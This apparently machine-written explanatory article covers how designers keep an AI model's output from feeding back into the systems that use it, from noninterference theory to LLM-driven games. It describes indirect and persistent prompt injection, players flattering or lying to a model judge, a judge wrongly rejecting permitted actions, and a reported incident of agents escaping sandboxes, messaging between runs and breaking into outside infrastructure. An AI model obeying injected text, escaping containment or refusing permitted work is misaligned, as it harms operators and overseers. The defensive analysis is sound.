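# Keeping an AI model's output from feeding back into the system that uses it

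## What it means for a model's output to stay one-way

Many programs use an AI model only to produce something for a person to look at, such as a summary, a picture or advice. Ordinary code computes the facts, keeps the records and decides who may do what, and none of that code reads the model's output. Designers often claim this arrangement as a safety property, because if the output cannot change the records, then neither can a model that is mistaken or that an attacker has manipulated, and nobody has to prove that the model behaves well. The reasoning comes from computer security, where engineers have tried since the 1970s to build dependable systems out of parts they do not trust. It is sound, but it covers only the routes that designers think to block. Output can also return by other routes, some of which involve people.

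### A weather bulletin and five ways back

Suppose a river authority runs a weather simulation every morning that uses physical equations and gauge readings to compute the next day's rainfall and river levels. A program copies some of these numbers into a prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. The model writes a bulletin of a few sentences, and the program displays it on a screen in the control room.

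The *simulation* is the part of such a program that computes and keeps the facts. The *interface* is the part that shows output to a person and takes their input, here a screen and keyboard for the duty officer. The *protected state* is the data, settings and permissions that the model's output is not supposed to change, such as the river levels, the positions of the sluice gates and the list of people who may move them. In this program's *data flow*, numbers go from the simulation to the model, text goes from the model to the screen, and nothing goes back, which makes the model a *one-way producer*. If it writes that the river will fall when the simulation shows it rising, the bulletin is wrong and may mislead someone, but the stored river level does not change.

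Small changes to the program open a *return path*, a route by which the model's output comes to influence the system or the model's own later inputs:

- A second program scans the bulletin for the words "flood warning" and raises the alert level in a database when it finds them. Software now interprets the text, so a phrase that the model chose for its readers works as a command.
- The developers ask the model to end each bulletin with a flag, "gate open" or "gate closed", and a controller moves a sluice gate accordingly. This one is deliberate.
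- The program stores the bulletin and adds it to tomorrow's prompt, perhaps to keep the style consistent. The river levels are untouched, but the model now reads its own earlier output. Stored material that a program reads again later is *persistent state*.
- The duty officer reads that the river will rise and opens the gate from the keyboard. No software carried anything from the bulletin to the gate.
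- The authority publishes its bulletins, and a year later a developer collects them as training data for a new model. This path may run through another company, and it closes only when somebody installs the new model.

Storage matters because of an attack called *prompt injection*. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define it as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. The attack is indirect when the instructions are in a document, web page or email that the application later feeds to the model. In the weather program, a volunteer who reports rainfall could write in the comment field that the bulletin must announce a closed bridge. According to *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article by the security consultancy NCC Group, current models have no architectural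 mechanism for distinguishing data from instructions in a prompt. The article also shows how an injection can outlast the document that carried it. In its example, a malicious product review gets a model to repeat an instruction in its summary. The summary stays in the conversation history, so the model processes the instruction again at every later turn. Putting yesterday's weather bulletin in today's prompt would carry an injected instruction forward in the same way.

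The damage the volunteer can do depends on the software around the model. Natanzi and Tang note that a model that only emits text may produce misinformation or unsafe content, while the same model with access to files, email or robots can turn faulty text into an effect outside the program. In the original design, the planted comment puts a false sentence on a screen, but in the version with the flag, a similar comment could open the gate.

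### Noninterference

Computer scientists can state precisely what it means for one part of a system to have no effect on another. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a system as a machine with a state, users who issue commands that change the state, and outputs that each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This holds if, for every possible sequence of commands, the second group would see the same outputs if the first group's commands were deleted. In one of the paper's examples, if the commands that create, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, they can never change what that user reads from the file.

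The idea carries over to a program with a model in it. Let s be the protected state before a step, m the model's output, and u the input from outside, which here means the officer's typing and also the gauge readings. Let F be the function by which the program's code computes the next protected state. The model does not interfere with the protected state if

F(s, u, m) = F(s, u, m′) for all s, u, m and m′.

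This means that swapping one bulletin for any other doesn't change the state. Purdue University's lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* state the property for ordinary programs in the same form, holding one set of inputs fixed while the other varies. (Goguen and Meseguer delete commands rather than replace an output, but m can be an empty bulletin, so deletion is a special case of replacement.) In the original weather program, F does arithmetic on s and u and never uses m, so the equation holds trivially. With the gate flag it fails, because a bulletin ending in "gate open" and one ending in "gate closed" lead to different states. One such pair disproves the property, but testing a thousand bulletins and finding no change would not prove it.

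The equation describes a single step, but applying it repeatedly covers a run of any length. Suppose two runs start from the same state and receive the same outside inputs but different bulletins. By the equation, their states are equal after the first step, so the second step also starts from equal states, and so on for as long as the program runs. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the general form of this argument, known as the unwinding theorem, which derives security over whole sequences from conditions on individual steps. One condition is that two states which look alike to an observer must still look alike after the same action. Stored output can violate this condition if the designers leave the archive of old bulletins out of the protected state because it is "only text", and a maintenance routine later reads the archive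 to set alert thresholds. Two states can then agree on everything protected but have different archives, and their protected parts can differ after the routine runs. The designers can either stop the routine from reading the archive or count the archive as state and acknowledge that the model writes to it.

One limit on what a claim of noninterference establishes is that the definition holds u fixed. Suppose the officer opens the gate after reading one bulletin but would have left it shut after reading another. The equation holds for each of those inputs, since the code treats the keystroke the same way whatever was on the screen. But the keystroke itself depended on the bulletin. If U(m) is what the officer types after reading m, then F(s, U(m), m) and F(s, U(m′), m′) can differ by any amount. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users can presumably get information in other ways outside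 the system, and say they do not attempt to describe those ways. A proof of noninterference therefore covers the software but not influence through the user.

The second is that the designers choose what s contains, so a statement that the model "cannot affect the system" means little without a list of what counts as the system. If they list only the computed river levels, the version with the gate flag passes, because the code still derives those levels from s and u alone. The open gate does change the real river, and the gauges pick that up the next morning, but gauge readings belong to u. If the designers list the prompt archive as well, even storing bulletins, which looks harmless, fails. The problem also arises in real systems. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference specifications behind a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small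 ways, which makes it harder to tell what each proof implies for security.

Interface programmers also use the term "one-way data flow", but more loosely. The documentation of Redux, a library for managing the state of web applications, describes a small program as a state, a view computed from that state, and actions that occur in response to user input and trigger updates to the state. Data therefore moves in a loop that passes through the user. The rule only forbids the view from changing the state on its own, outside this pattern. The documentation gives predictable code, structure and maintainability as the reasons for the rule, and makes no claim about untrusted components. The pattern still helps anyone who wants a security boundary, because it puts changes to shared state in one place where a reviewer can look for them.

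### How much gets through

When a program does let the model influence the protected state, the *channel width* measures how much influence the model has. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different next states that F can produce when s and u are fixed and m ranges over every possible output, measured in bits per step. Noninterference allows exactly one next state, so the width is log₂ 1 = 0. A flag that opens or closes one gate allows two states, or one bit. Three gates with separate flags allow eight, or three bits, and a gate that the model can set to any whole percentage from 0 to 100 allows 101, or about 6.7 bits. The width depends on how many different effects the code accepts, not on how many different outputs the model can write. If the controller ignores everything in a bulletin except a flag for one gate, the width is one bit, however the bulletin is worded.

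The related field of quantitative information flow measures how much information an output carries about an input. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests it as one possible direction for tracking data through a language model, which nobody can yet do precisely.

A narrow channel is easier to reason about, but it isn't necessarily safe. When the model's output is a single bit that opens or closes the gate, a reviewer can check both effects. If the river is high and a town lies below the gate, opening it can drown people. By contrast, a model that picks a background colour from 256 choices controls eight bits and has almost no power. The number of possible outcomes also grows with repeated choices. A model that decides once a day whether to open the gate can produce more than a billion different schedules over thirty days, and some of them may do harm that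 no single opening would.

Many designs therefore have the model make a *validated proposal*, a structured change that ordinary code checks before it takes effect. Strict noninterference cannot describe such a program, because the model does affect the state. Rushby's report covers this kind of case, using the example of a device that encrypts messages for a network. Message bodies must pass through the encryption unit and headers through a separate bypass, and the policy allows no other channel between the plaintext side and the network side. In the river example, the equivalent policy is that the bulletin may influence the gate only through the checker. Rushby adds in a footnote that specifying what the components in the middle must do is a separate problem. For example, a checker that accepts "gate open" at any water level would satisfy the flow policy but still let the town flood.

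### Integrity and confidentiality

Everything so far concerns *integrity*, or what may change the state, rather than *confidentiality*, or what may leak out of it. Military computer security concentrated on leaks at first, and MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force, addressed integrity. Biba's strict integrity rule lets a program read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and change only data no more trustworthy than itself, so nothing passes from less trusted places to more trusted ones. The report illustrates the difference between integrity and confidentiality with a database of interstate transport routes. Logistics programs would depend on the database in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to alter it, but nearly everyone may read it, and no single secrecy level can express both requirements.

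The weather bulletin meets the integrity requirement but may still fail on confidentiality. If the prompt contains the gatekeeper's private telephone number, the model can print that number on the screen without changing any record. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Biba's work, explains that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but can introduce bad data without having read anything. Keeping the telephone number out of the prompt therefore stops the model from leaking it, but no restriction on the prompt can stop the model from writing something false, so the program has to protect integrity by controlling where it sends the text.

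MITRE's report also examines a more flexible rule, in which a program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. NCC Group recommends almost the same thing for language models. If a model reads a developer's instructions, a user's question and public product reviews, the application should trust it only as much as an anonymous reviewer, and should switch off its other capabilities while it handles such text. Biba had already noticed that, under this rule, a program that has read one poor source may lose permission to change the data it needs for its work, and that only a restart restores it. An assistant that has to both read web pages and send email has the same problem. CaMeL and related designs address this by having one model plan while another reads the untrusted text.

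### Why designers claim the boundary as a safety property

People can check this kind of boundary by inspecting code. A reviewer traces the model's output through the program's variables and confirms that no instruction that writes to the protected state uses that output. Nobody can do the equivalent with the billions of numbers inside a language model. Watching the program run is not enough. According to Purdue University's notes, noninterference concerns how a program behaves on different inputs, so no single run can show it, and the analysis needs the source code. A correct design document is not enough either. Goguen and Meseguer call for one proof that the design satisfies the policy and another that the code satisfies the design. One reason for this caution, according to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, is that security properties tend not to survive when engineers develop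 a system step by step, whereas plain prohibitions on some undesirable behaviour do.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and noninterference is harder to define for randomised programs, according to Purdue's notes. The boundary avoids most of this difficulty because F treats the finished bulletin as a fixed input, however the model produced it. Only the code on the far side of the boundary has to be deterministic.

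The other advantage is that the result holds for any model, because the equation covers every possible output, including that of a better, broken or hostile model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its position on this point. It treats the model as an *untrusted component*, meaning that the security argument assumes nothing about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation. Operating systems treat the programs they run in much the same way. The paper's reasons are partly historical. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers robust to malicious inputs, but attackers kept getting past the defences, and the paper reports the same pattern with language models. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. But it concedes that defences inside the model can substantially reduce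 successful attacks, and that controls outside it can reduce performance and usefulness.

Keeping the output one-way depends on certain parts of the system working correctly, which security engineers call the *trusted computing base*. The position paper includes in it the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the written policy and the *reference monitor*, the component that permits or rejects each action. *Complete mediation* requires every request from the untrusted side to pass through the monitor. Updates to persistent state count as requests too, so the monitor must also check a program's attempt to save a bulletin for tomorrow's prompt. A monitor cannot recognise interference by watching one run, but it can deny the model every write to the protected state. Rushby uses his unwinding theorem to show how simple access rules like this one can guarantee noninterference. Some industrial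 plants instead enforce the direction in hardware, with a link that can only send data out.

The position paper is explicit about the limits of all this:

- The guarantee depends on the policy, on the correct operation of the trusted parts and on complete mediation. Enforcing a policy does not show that the policy says what its authors intended, and the paper lists verifying that as an open research problem.
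- The model may attack the trusted parts themselves. The code that displays the bulletin must withstand any text at all, including text that exploits a bug in it.
- False or deceptive output lies outside the paper's scope. A bulletin that invents a flood violates no rule about actions.
- People are a weak link. A user may approve a request without understanding it, an administrator may write too generous a policy, and a developer may introduce a bug into the monitor.

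The last item is hard to reconcile with common advice. NCC Group recommends that most applications ask a person to confirm before a model's request changes anything, using a button that does not depend on the model. For the sluice gate, this is clearly better than an automatic flag. But the model's output can then reach the gate through the officer instead of through software, and if the officer knows the state of the river only from the bulletin, the confirmation adds very little.

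Complete mediation is hard to achieve in large systems, and the position paper discusses a case in which it failed. OpenAI was running agents, models that act through software tools, in training and internal evaluations, with some model-level safeguards switched off. The sandboxes restricted direct network connections but allowed access to a shared package registry, a service from which programs fetch software libraries, and that service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The agents used it to reach the internet and to pass messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes the incident to incomplete implementations, which left shared services and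 indirect routes uncovered. It argues that the incident does not show that containment fails in principle, although some critics conclude from such incidents that no boundary will hold a sufficiently capable model. The paper's reasoning seems right, but it is only modestly reassuring, since a model can escape through a single indirect route that the engineers missed. In the weather program, the counterpart of the package registry might be a shared folder that the bulletin program writes to and the gate controller also reads.

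## Games in which an engine keeps the state and a model writes the story

In a text adventure, the player types what their character does and the program answers with a paragraph of story. Older games such as *Zork* matched the typed words to a fixed list of commands, whose effects programmers had written in advance. A language model can respond to any sentence, but a model that only continues a story keeps no separate record of what is true in it. *PAYADOR* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from AI Dungeon, a game that runs on a language model. The player's character, a police officer, reached for a bazooka, and the game replied that there was only a pistol and a badge. When the player then typed that they were taking the bazooka from the right pocket of their bag, the game replied that it was there.

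Many developers have therefore moved the inventory, the map and the locks back into ordinary code, which they call the *engine*. The engine is the simulation, in the terms of the weather example, and its records are the protected state. Designs differ in what the model can do to those records. In the strictest, the model only narrates what the engine has already decided. A looser design lets it emit a tag from a short list, which the engine obeys, and another lets it propose changes that the engine checks first. (Games in which a model generates the whole world frame by frame are a separate case.)

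### The engine decides and the model narrates

Hobbyist developers call the strictest design "program-first". *Pattern: Program-First Architecture*, a page that records advice from a developers' chat community, describes a pipeline in which a parser turns the player's sentence into a structured action, such as a verb and a target. The engine then checks whether the rules allow the action, rolls any dice and works out the result. Other code saves the result and writes it out as a terse list of events, which the model turns into two or three sentences of prose.

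In the page's sample program, an attack succeeds if a twenty-sided die shows 12 or more, and the engine then picks a damage figure from 1 to 8. The engine settles the result before it sends the model anything. Noninterference holds as it did in the original weather program if dice rolls count as outside input. A developer can switch to a small, cheap model for the narration, and only the prose gets worse. The page recommends the design for models of seven to nine billion parameters, which are too unreliable to make the decisions.

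The story and the state can still disagree, and in the sample program they do so by accident. The program's stand-in for the model always returns the same sentence, in which the guard staggers back wounded, even after a miss. After a hit, the guard's health doesn't change either, because the sample state has no field for it and the code skips missing fields. These are shortcuts in a teaching example, but in a real game, a player who read that sentence might press the attack, believing the guard nearly beaten. The story would then feed back into the game through the player, just as the bulletin feeds back through the duty officer.

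The parser can also misread the player. The sample parser takes the last word of the sentence as the target, so "I attack the guard with my sword" becomes an attack on the sword. According to the page, a lightweight language model may do this job. The engine would then be independent of the narrator but would depend on the parsing model, which could choose the wrong action for the player, but only from those the rules allow.

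The *Pattern* page cites ChatBotRPG as an implementation. Its Python code checks, for instance, whether the game clock shows midnight, and if so adds a line about church bells to the model's prompt. The prompt also tells the model not to describe the outcome of actions. A model can fail to follow that instruction, so the protection has to come from the Python code, which handles movement, combat and inventory. The page gives no measurements from play. It lists as drawbacks that developers must write and maintain an engine as well as prompts, and that they can't easily add a new game mechanic by rewording a prompt.

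### A tag that opens a door

The software developer Ian Bicking built a text adventure called Intra for a hackathon and described it in a 2025 blog post. He wanted the game to have "ground truth", meaning facts that don't depend on what would suit the story, such as whether the player holds the key, whether the door is locked and which room the player is in. He argues that in games without ground truth, players win by steering the plot until their success is the only thing that could happen next.

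Since the player can type anything, Intra first has a model rewrite the input as an attempt. "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement" becomes an attempt by the player to provoke a disagreement between them. Speech and unrestricted movement happen without a check. For anything else, a second prompt gives the model the situation, the attempt and a dice roll, and has it answer questions, including whether the action is possible, how hard it is, and what success and failure would look like. The model may base the outcome on the roll or on something else, such as the plot.

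The model's answer usually only adds to the story. In the Foyer, the prompt also includes an instruction that if the player attempts anything to do with unlocking the door or handling a computer pad, the attempt succeeds and the model should add a removeRestriction tag with the name of the next room. When the code finds the tag, it unlocks the door. Bicking chose the effect in advance and left the model to judge whether the player had done enough. If the code accepts no other tag at that point, the model controls only one bit of the game's state, which is whether the door is unlocked. A wrong judgement would then only open the door too early, which matters little because the door was easy to open anyway.

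Bicking calls the remaining outcomes "ungrounded resolutions". The model describes an event without changing any formal state, but the description enters the history that later prompts include. Suppose the player insults Marta at lunch. Intra has no field for her mood, but the prompt for her next line contains the insult, so the model will probably write her a cold reply. The history is state that the model writes, like the weather bulletin in tomorrow's prompt, but here the designer wants it to affect later output. Code limits what each character's prompt includes, leaving out events in other rooms and other characters' thoughts.

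The model's narration can still affect the door, because the prompts include a record of past events. The lock receives only one bit from the model, whether or not it emits the tag, but anything in the story so far can influence that bit. The narrated world also has gaps. Bicking points out that if the model describes a mysterious sound behind a door, nothing is there until the player opens the door and the model makes something up.

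### Plan, diff, validate, apply

Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, let a model propose changes to almost anything in the game and put the checks afterwards. Their state is a tree of files in JSON, a text format for structured data. One file holds the player's position and the time of day, and others hold towns, characters, quests and relationships. Every turn follows a procedure with four steps:

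1. *Plan.* The program collects the part of the state that bears on the player's input, such as the current location and the characters close enough to notice, and puts it in the prompt.
2. *Diff.* The model returns a passage of story together with a list of proposed changes. Each change names a place in the state, an operation and a new value.
3. *Validate.* The program checks each proposed change separately.
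4. *Apply.* The program commits the valid changes in one go, so that if any write fails, none takes effect. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the new state, and adds the turn to a log from which a developer can recover every earlier state.

The validation step is the conjunction of three tests. For a proposed change δ, an actor with permissions c and a set of game rules R,

Valid(δ) = SchemaOK(δ) ∧ PermOK(δ, c) ∧ RuleOK(δ, R).

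The schema test checks whether the change has the right form, for example whether the field exists and accepts this kind of value. The permission test checks whether whoever proposes the change may write to that part of the state, and anything not explicitly allowed is forbidden. The rule test checks whether the game's rules permit the change.

In the paper's worked example, the player moves from the town square to a tavern. The program puts the location, a barkeep and a guard into the prompt. The model writes that a heavy oak door opens onto a smell of ale and that Milo the barkeep looks up, and it proposes setting the player's position to the Rusty Anchor tavern. The position field exists, players may change their own position, and walking into a public tavern requires no test of skill, so the program accepts the change and saves the new position to the file. A proposal to rewrite the town's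 law on weapons in the same turn should fail the permission test, because the player may not change that file.

None of the three tests compares the change with what the player asked for. In the working version, the model produces the story and the changes in a single reply, and the program takes the player's action from the proposed change. If the player typed that they were sitting down by the fountain and the model moved them to the tavern, the change would pass unless a rule covered it. The permission test is also weak because, in the example, the model's reply names the player as the actor. A model could name an actor with wider permissions, so the test protects the state only if the program independently establishes who is proposing each change.

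There is little evidence so far on how well this works, and Huang and colleagues present it as work in progress. About five people tried the game informally over three months. The researchers picked 15 incidents from its logs to show the design in operation. In one, something the story had named returned sixteen turns later because the program had put its record back into the prompt. Because these incidents were chosen as illustrations, they can't show how often the design fails. The researchers also built a test to compare a model alone, the same model with the state in its prompt, and the full system, with another model scoring the results. They tried it on one to three scenes of a few turns each, and the scores varied so much that they report no effect size. They have designed a study with players but not yet run it.

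The tests also cover only what the structured state contains. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved between the left hand and the right. No field recorded which hand, so no test applied. The paper suggests adding more fields or a separate check on the narration. A field would put the correct hand into every prompt, but the model could still write the wrong one, because the system does not validate the prose. The model also writes its story before the program has accepted the changes, so a passage can describe an event that the program then refuses. The game evidently handles some of these cases, since the paper mentions refusals that the game narrates to the player.

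Some of the model's prose is allowed into the state. One character's long-term memory of an early encounter included the phrase "the first companion I could trust". The program feeds such memories back into later prompts, as assistants with stored memories do. A schema test can check that a memory is text in the right field, but not whether the player earned that trust.

### Wrong proposals that passed the checks

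PAYADOR, the system that Góngora and colleagues built after their experience with AI Dungeon, keeps a much smaller state. It records items, places and characters, each with a few descriptive sentences. Each turn, the model receives the player's sentence and the part of the world that the player can see or reach. It then lists which objects moved, which blocked passages opened and where the player went. In a repeat of the bazooka test, a player who owned only an apple typed that they were leaving their bazooka on the floor. The model listed the bazooka as moved to the hall, but the code found no bazooka in the inventory and changed nothing.

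In the narration, the bazooka still fell to the floor. The mistake did not reach later prompts, because PAYADOR builds each prompt from the recorded state and keeps no transcript. Intra would have added the same sentence to its history, and later prompts would have included a bazooka that the code had no record of.

This kind of check catches references to things that don't exist. It missed a player entering a locked kitchen without a key because the kitchen was on the map and the code accepted the model's judgement that the player could go in.

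The first paper offered only examples like these. For a follow-up, Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, had eight people play two short scenarios. Half played in English and half in Spanish, and in each language half the games used Gemini 1.5 Flash and half Llama 3 70B, two models from 2024. In the first scenario, a girl has to get her pet turtle out of a locked garden and carry it to the kitchen. In the second, a gaucho has to put out a wall of fire by magic and answer a riddle to reach a prisoner in a cell. The researchers then went through every turn by hand, separating the model's wrong proposals from cases in which the proposals were right but the program couldn't carry out what the player meant. Added up over the eight players, their counts are:

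| Source of the error | Turtle scenario | Riddle scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model: moving an item | 15 | 1 |
| Model: unblocking a passage | 1 | 6 |
| Model: moving the player | 2 | 5 |
| Program: fixed order of changes | 7 | 0 |
| Program: no memory of earlier turns | 1 | 0 |

All eight players finished both scenarios. The error counts aren't rates, because players took different numbers of turns, and a sample this small is weak evidence about which model is better. The errors' effect on the state matters more than their number. All the item errors in the turtle scenario came from the turtle's pet name, Hojita, which appeared in the stored description of the world and which players used. The model sometimes proposed moving "Hojita", and the code rejected the move because it didn't recognise that as the name of an object. This check protected the state but blocked a sensible move. The seven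 ordering errors didn't damage the records either. The program always moves items before it moves the player, so it couldn't carry the turtle into the kitchen and then put it down.

The riddle errors did change the state wrongly. In two sessions, the player gave a wrong answer and the model opened the cell anyway, although the right answer was in its prompt. The engine also had the right answer in the puzzle's record, so the code could have compared the player's answer with it. A plain comparison would reject correct answers in unexpected wording, which is a good reason to use a model here. But the researchers' passage check did not use the answer, so the model's output alone determined whether the puzzle counted as solved.

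### Friendship and gifts in Where Winds Meet

*Where Winds Meet* is a free role-playing game set in the tenth century, made by the Chinese company Everstone Studio. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* reported that about 190,000 people were playing at once on Steam when players began to test its chatbot characters in November 2025. Players type or speak to these characters, who can become friends and then occasionally send gifts. PCGamesN reported that before befriending the player, a character may ask them to hide some treasure or to come back with more experience.

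Players found that they could skip the errand. One method was to repeat the end of each of the character's lines as a question. A player told to find a buried chest asks "The buried treasure chest?" and continues this way until the character thanks them and ends the conversation. Kotaku (2025) describes a player who finished a quest like this. The other method was to claim in brackets, which the characters use for their own actions, that the task was done. The character then responds as though it were. Characters also accepted stranger false claims. One player persuaded a guard called Zhao Dali that he had fathered a child with the player's character, then demanded child support.

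How the game turns a conversation into friendship isn't public. In a written interview for FRVR's *NetEase Games has not banned Generative AI for developers, despite reports*, the studio said that it mainly uses AI as a supporting tool, and gave its face-modelling system as an example. A player guide, All Things How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners*, infers that each character has a hidden condition, such as Zhao Dali coming to believe that he might find a wife, and that the game awards friendship when the conversation meets it. If the guide is right, a model probably decides whether the condition is met, and code then awards the friendship. That model could be the one that writes the character's lines or a second one that reads the transcript. The tricks are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

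On this reading, the designers left the model to judge whether the player had done what the character asked, based on a conversation half written by the player. In that conversation, a bracketed action looks the same whether it happened in the game or the player made it up. Intra's rewriting step addresses this problem because it would turn "(hands over the chest)" into an attempt to hand over a chest, whose outcome still has to be decided.

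The game appears to grant friendship whenever the model judges the task done. It could also require the engine's own records to show that the task is done, for example because the chest is in the player's inventory. The model could then still withhold friendship from a player who had found the chest, but no conversation could earn it for a player who hadn't. The model could pass one bit to the engine after the player had done the task and none before. If the game used the records alone, the character's lines would be pure narration.

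This fix works only if the chest exists as an object in the game, and it may not if the character made up the errand in conversation. Some tasks have no record to check. Zhao Dali's problem is low self-esteem, and the player cheers him up by talking to him, so a player who invents a secret admirer for him has arguably solved the task rather than evaded it.

Little was at stake in these chats. According to All Things How, Zhao Dali's gifts include a card that raises a character's musicality by one point, and another character sends a book that adds a point of intelligence. Players can finish the main story without the chats. Loose judgement may well be sensible for rewards this small, but it would be a bad choice for anything that players can sell or that other players depend on.

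### A second model as referee

A developer can ask another model to do the checks instead of writing them in code. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) tries this in a simplified version of the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons. The program places characters on a map of squares and tracks their health. One model, the game master, tells the story. A second, the judge, receives each action a player types, along with a description of the room and the state of the game, and either passes the action on or rejects it with a reason.

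The researchers attacked the judge with eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery, false claims about the rulebook and an instruction to mark the action as valid. They used ten prompts of each kind and ran each prompt twenty times on each of four models. Most attempts failed. The attacks worked much more often on Llama 3.3 than on Gemma 2, even though Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 has nine billion. The researchers call the judge robust, but six of the nine experienced players who filled in a survey found the checks easy or fairly easy to get around.

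The judge also rejected actions it should have allowed. It rejected a female character's attempt to explore alone because she was a girl, but accepted the same action from a male character. It also rejected an arrow shot at a ghost because ghosts have no bodies. All nine players had at least one action rejected, and three thought the rejections were mostly or wholly unjustified.

Several of the attacks involved opening a chest from two squares away. The program has the map, so code could have measured the distance and blocked the move regardless of any flattery. A judging model is useful for questions that can't be answered from the game's records, such as whether a plan fits the story's theme. When it also judges distances, players can dispute a fact that the program could look up. The game also stores model-written summaries and notes on past events for later prompts, so a false claim that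 gets past the judge once may reappear as background in later turns.

### Why designers loosen the coupling

Tight control has a drawback that players notice. In a survey by Berlaimont and colleagues, six of the nine players felt that their choices had little or no effect on the game. The researchers attribute this partly to short prompts, which hold only recent events, and partly to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and adapting it to what players do. An engine that accepts only the moves its programmers thought of limits players' choices more directly.

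In the turtle scenario, the designers had provided a key and a hammer for getting through the locked door to the garden. One player instead climbed through a window mentioned in the description of the kitchen. No one had programmed the window, but the model judged that the player could now reach the garden, and the code updated the state. Góngora and colleagues count this as a success, and it is the kind of move a human game master would allow. But the same permission to unblock passages let two players into the cell after they answered its riddle incorrectly. A stricter check that required the key or the hammer to reach the garden would also have blocked the route through the window. A designer can have code check the riddle and let the model control access to the garden, but has to make this choice for each passage.

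Bicking makes a similar case for social consequences. A programmer who wants characters to hold grudges would normally have to define reputation scores, emotional states and rules for changing them. In Intra, the story can describe a character as envious or increasingly suspicious, and that description carries over into later prompts. He also hoped that a player might reach a goal in a valid way that no other player had found, which a fixed list of solutions rules out.

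The dungeon game in Spendlove and Kline's *An Initial Design for Generative Game Mechanics via LLM Function Emulation* lets the model decide more than either of these. Ordinary code handles movement and the inventory, but Llama 3.3 decides the result of every fight. It writes a short description, then rates the damage dealt and the damage received, each with one of five words from NONE to FATAL, which the code converts into a percentage of health. The two ratings allow 25 combinations, or about 4.6 bits per fight.

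The model can also affect the game by creating enemies. When a fight with a necromancer led to reinforcements, the model invented a Skeleton Archer and described it as a skeleton with a bow that supports the necromancer from a distance. The game stored only this description of the enemy, with no statistics. In later fights, the model read the description again and had the skeleton shoot arrows. The method's main attraction is that no programmer had to write special rules for the archer. But free text from the model is now part of the game's state and helps determine how much damage the player takes.

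Spendlove and Kline tested the combat prompt ten times in each of several situations. As expected, weak enemies mostly took heavy damage and dealt little, while strong ones dealt more. But swapping a small knife for a huge dragon-slaying sword did not have the expected effect. The player always dealt some damage and never received more than MEDIUM, even against an indestructible granite construct. The researchers had not asked for this and describe it as a design decision by the model. The prompt may partly explain it, because its sample fight has the player dealing MEDIUM damage and receiving NONE. The game had acquired a rule in the player's favour that nobody had written into the code, so a developer could find it only by running fights and counting the results.

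## Games in which the model itself is the simulation

A *neural game engine* is a model that generates a game's video one frame at a time, computing each frame from earlier generated frames and the player's key presses. In the dungeon game, a model decided every fight, but ordinary code kept the map and the inventory. A neural game engine has no such code, so its output has to come back as input to carry the game from one moment to the next.

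An ordinary game repeats a loop many times a second, updating its state from the player's input and then drawing the state on the screen. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, write the update as p(s | a, s′), the probability of a new state s given the player's action a and the old state s′. A separate function V turns the state into the picture o. In *DOOM*, a shooting game from 1993, s is the contents of the program's working memory and V is the drawing code. V is a one-way producer. The neural version replaces both parts with

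q(oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, a₁, …, aₙ),

which gives the probability of the next picture from the earlier pictures and the actions so far.

The state s does not appear in this formula. Suppose the player has 50 bullets and fires one, and the next picture shows 47. In the original game that would be a display error. Here the model generates later frames from the picture showing 47, so the player now has 47 bullets. In the notation of the weather example, the output m becomes part of the next state s. Noninterference fails at every step, and anything in the picture can affect later frames.

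### GameNGen's version of DOOM

Valevski and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a system of this kind called GameNGen. They first trained an agent to play *DOOM* by trial and error for 50 million steps, and recorded its play from the first random moves onwards so that the recordings covered different levels of skill. They then used 70 million examples from the recordings to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4, a *diffusion model*, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Stable Diffusion normally works from a text description. The researchers replaced the text with the player's actions and added the previous 64 frames. GameNGen generates 20 frames a second on a single Google chip, so 64 frames cover a little over three seconds.

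The frames that return to the model as input are compressed to about 5,000 numbers each. A separate component, the decoder, turns them into the pixels that the player sees. At first it blurred small details, especially in the status bar at the bottom of the screen, so the researchers retrained it. The retraining did not affect how the model generates later frames, because the pixels never go back into the model.

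In training, the model predicted each frame from earlier frames of the real game, but during play it predicts from frames it generated itself. A slightly flawed frame is unlike anything in the training data, so the next frame comes out worse. In a demonstration with the player standing still, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames. To prevent this, the researchers used *noise augmentation*. During training, they added varying amounts of random noise to the earlier frames, gave the model the noise level, and still required a clean next frame. In a comparison on 512 recorded sequences, the version trained without this step degraded after 10 to 20 frames, while the version trained with it did not.

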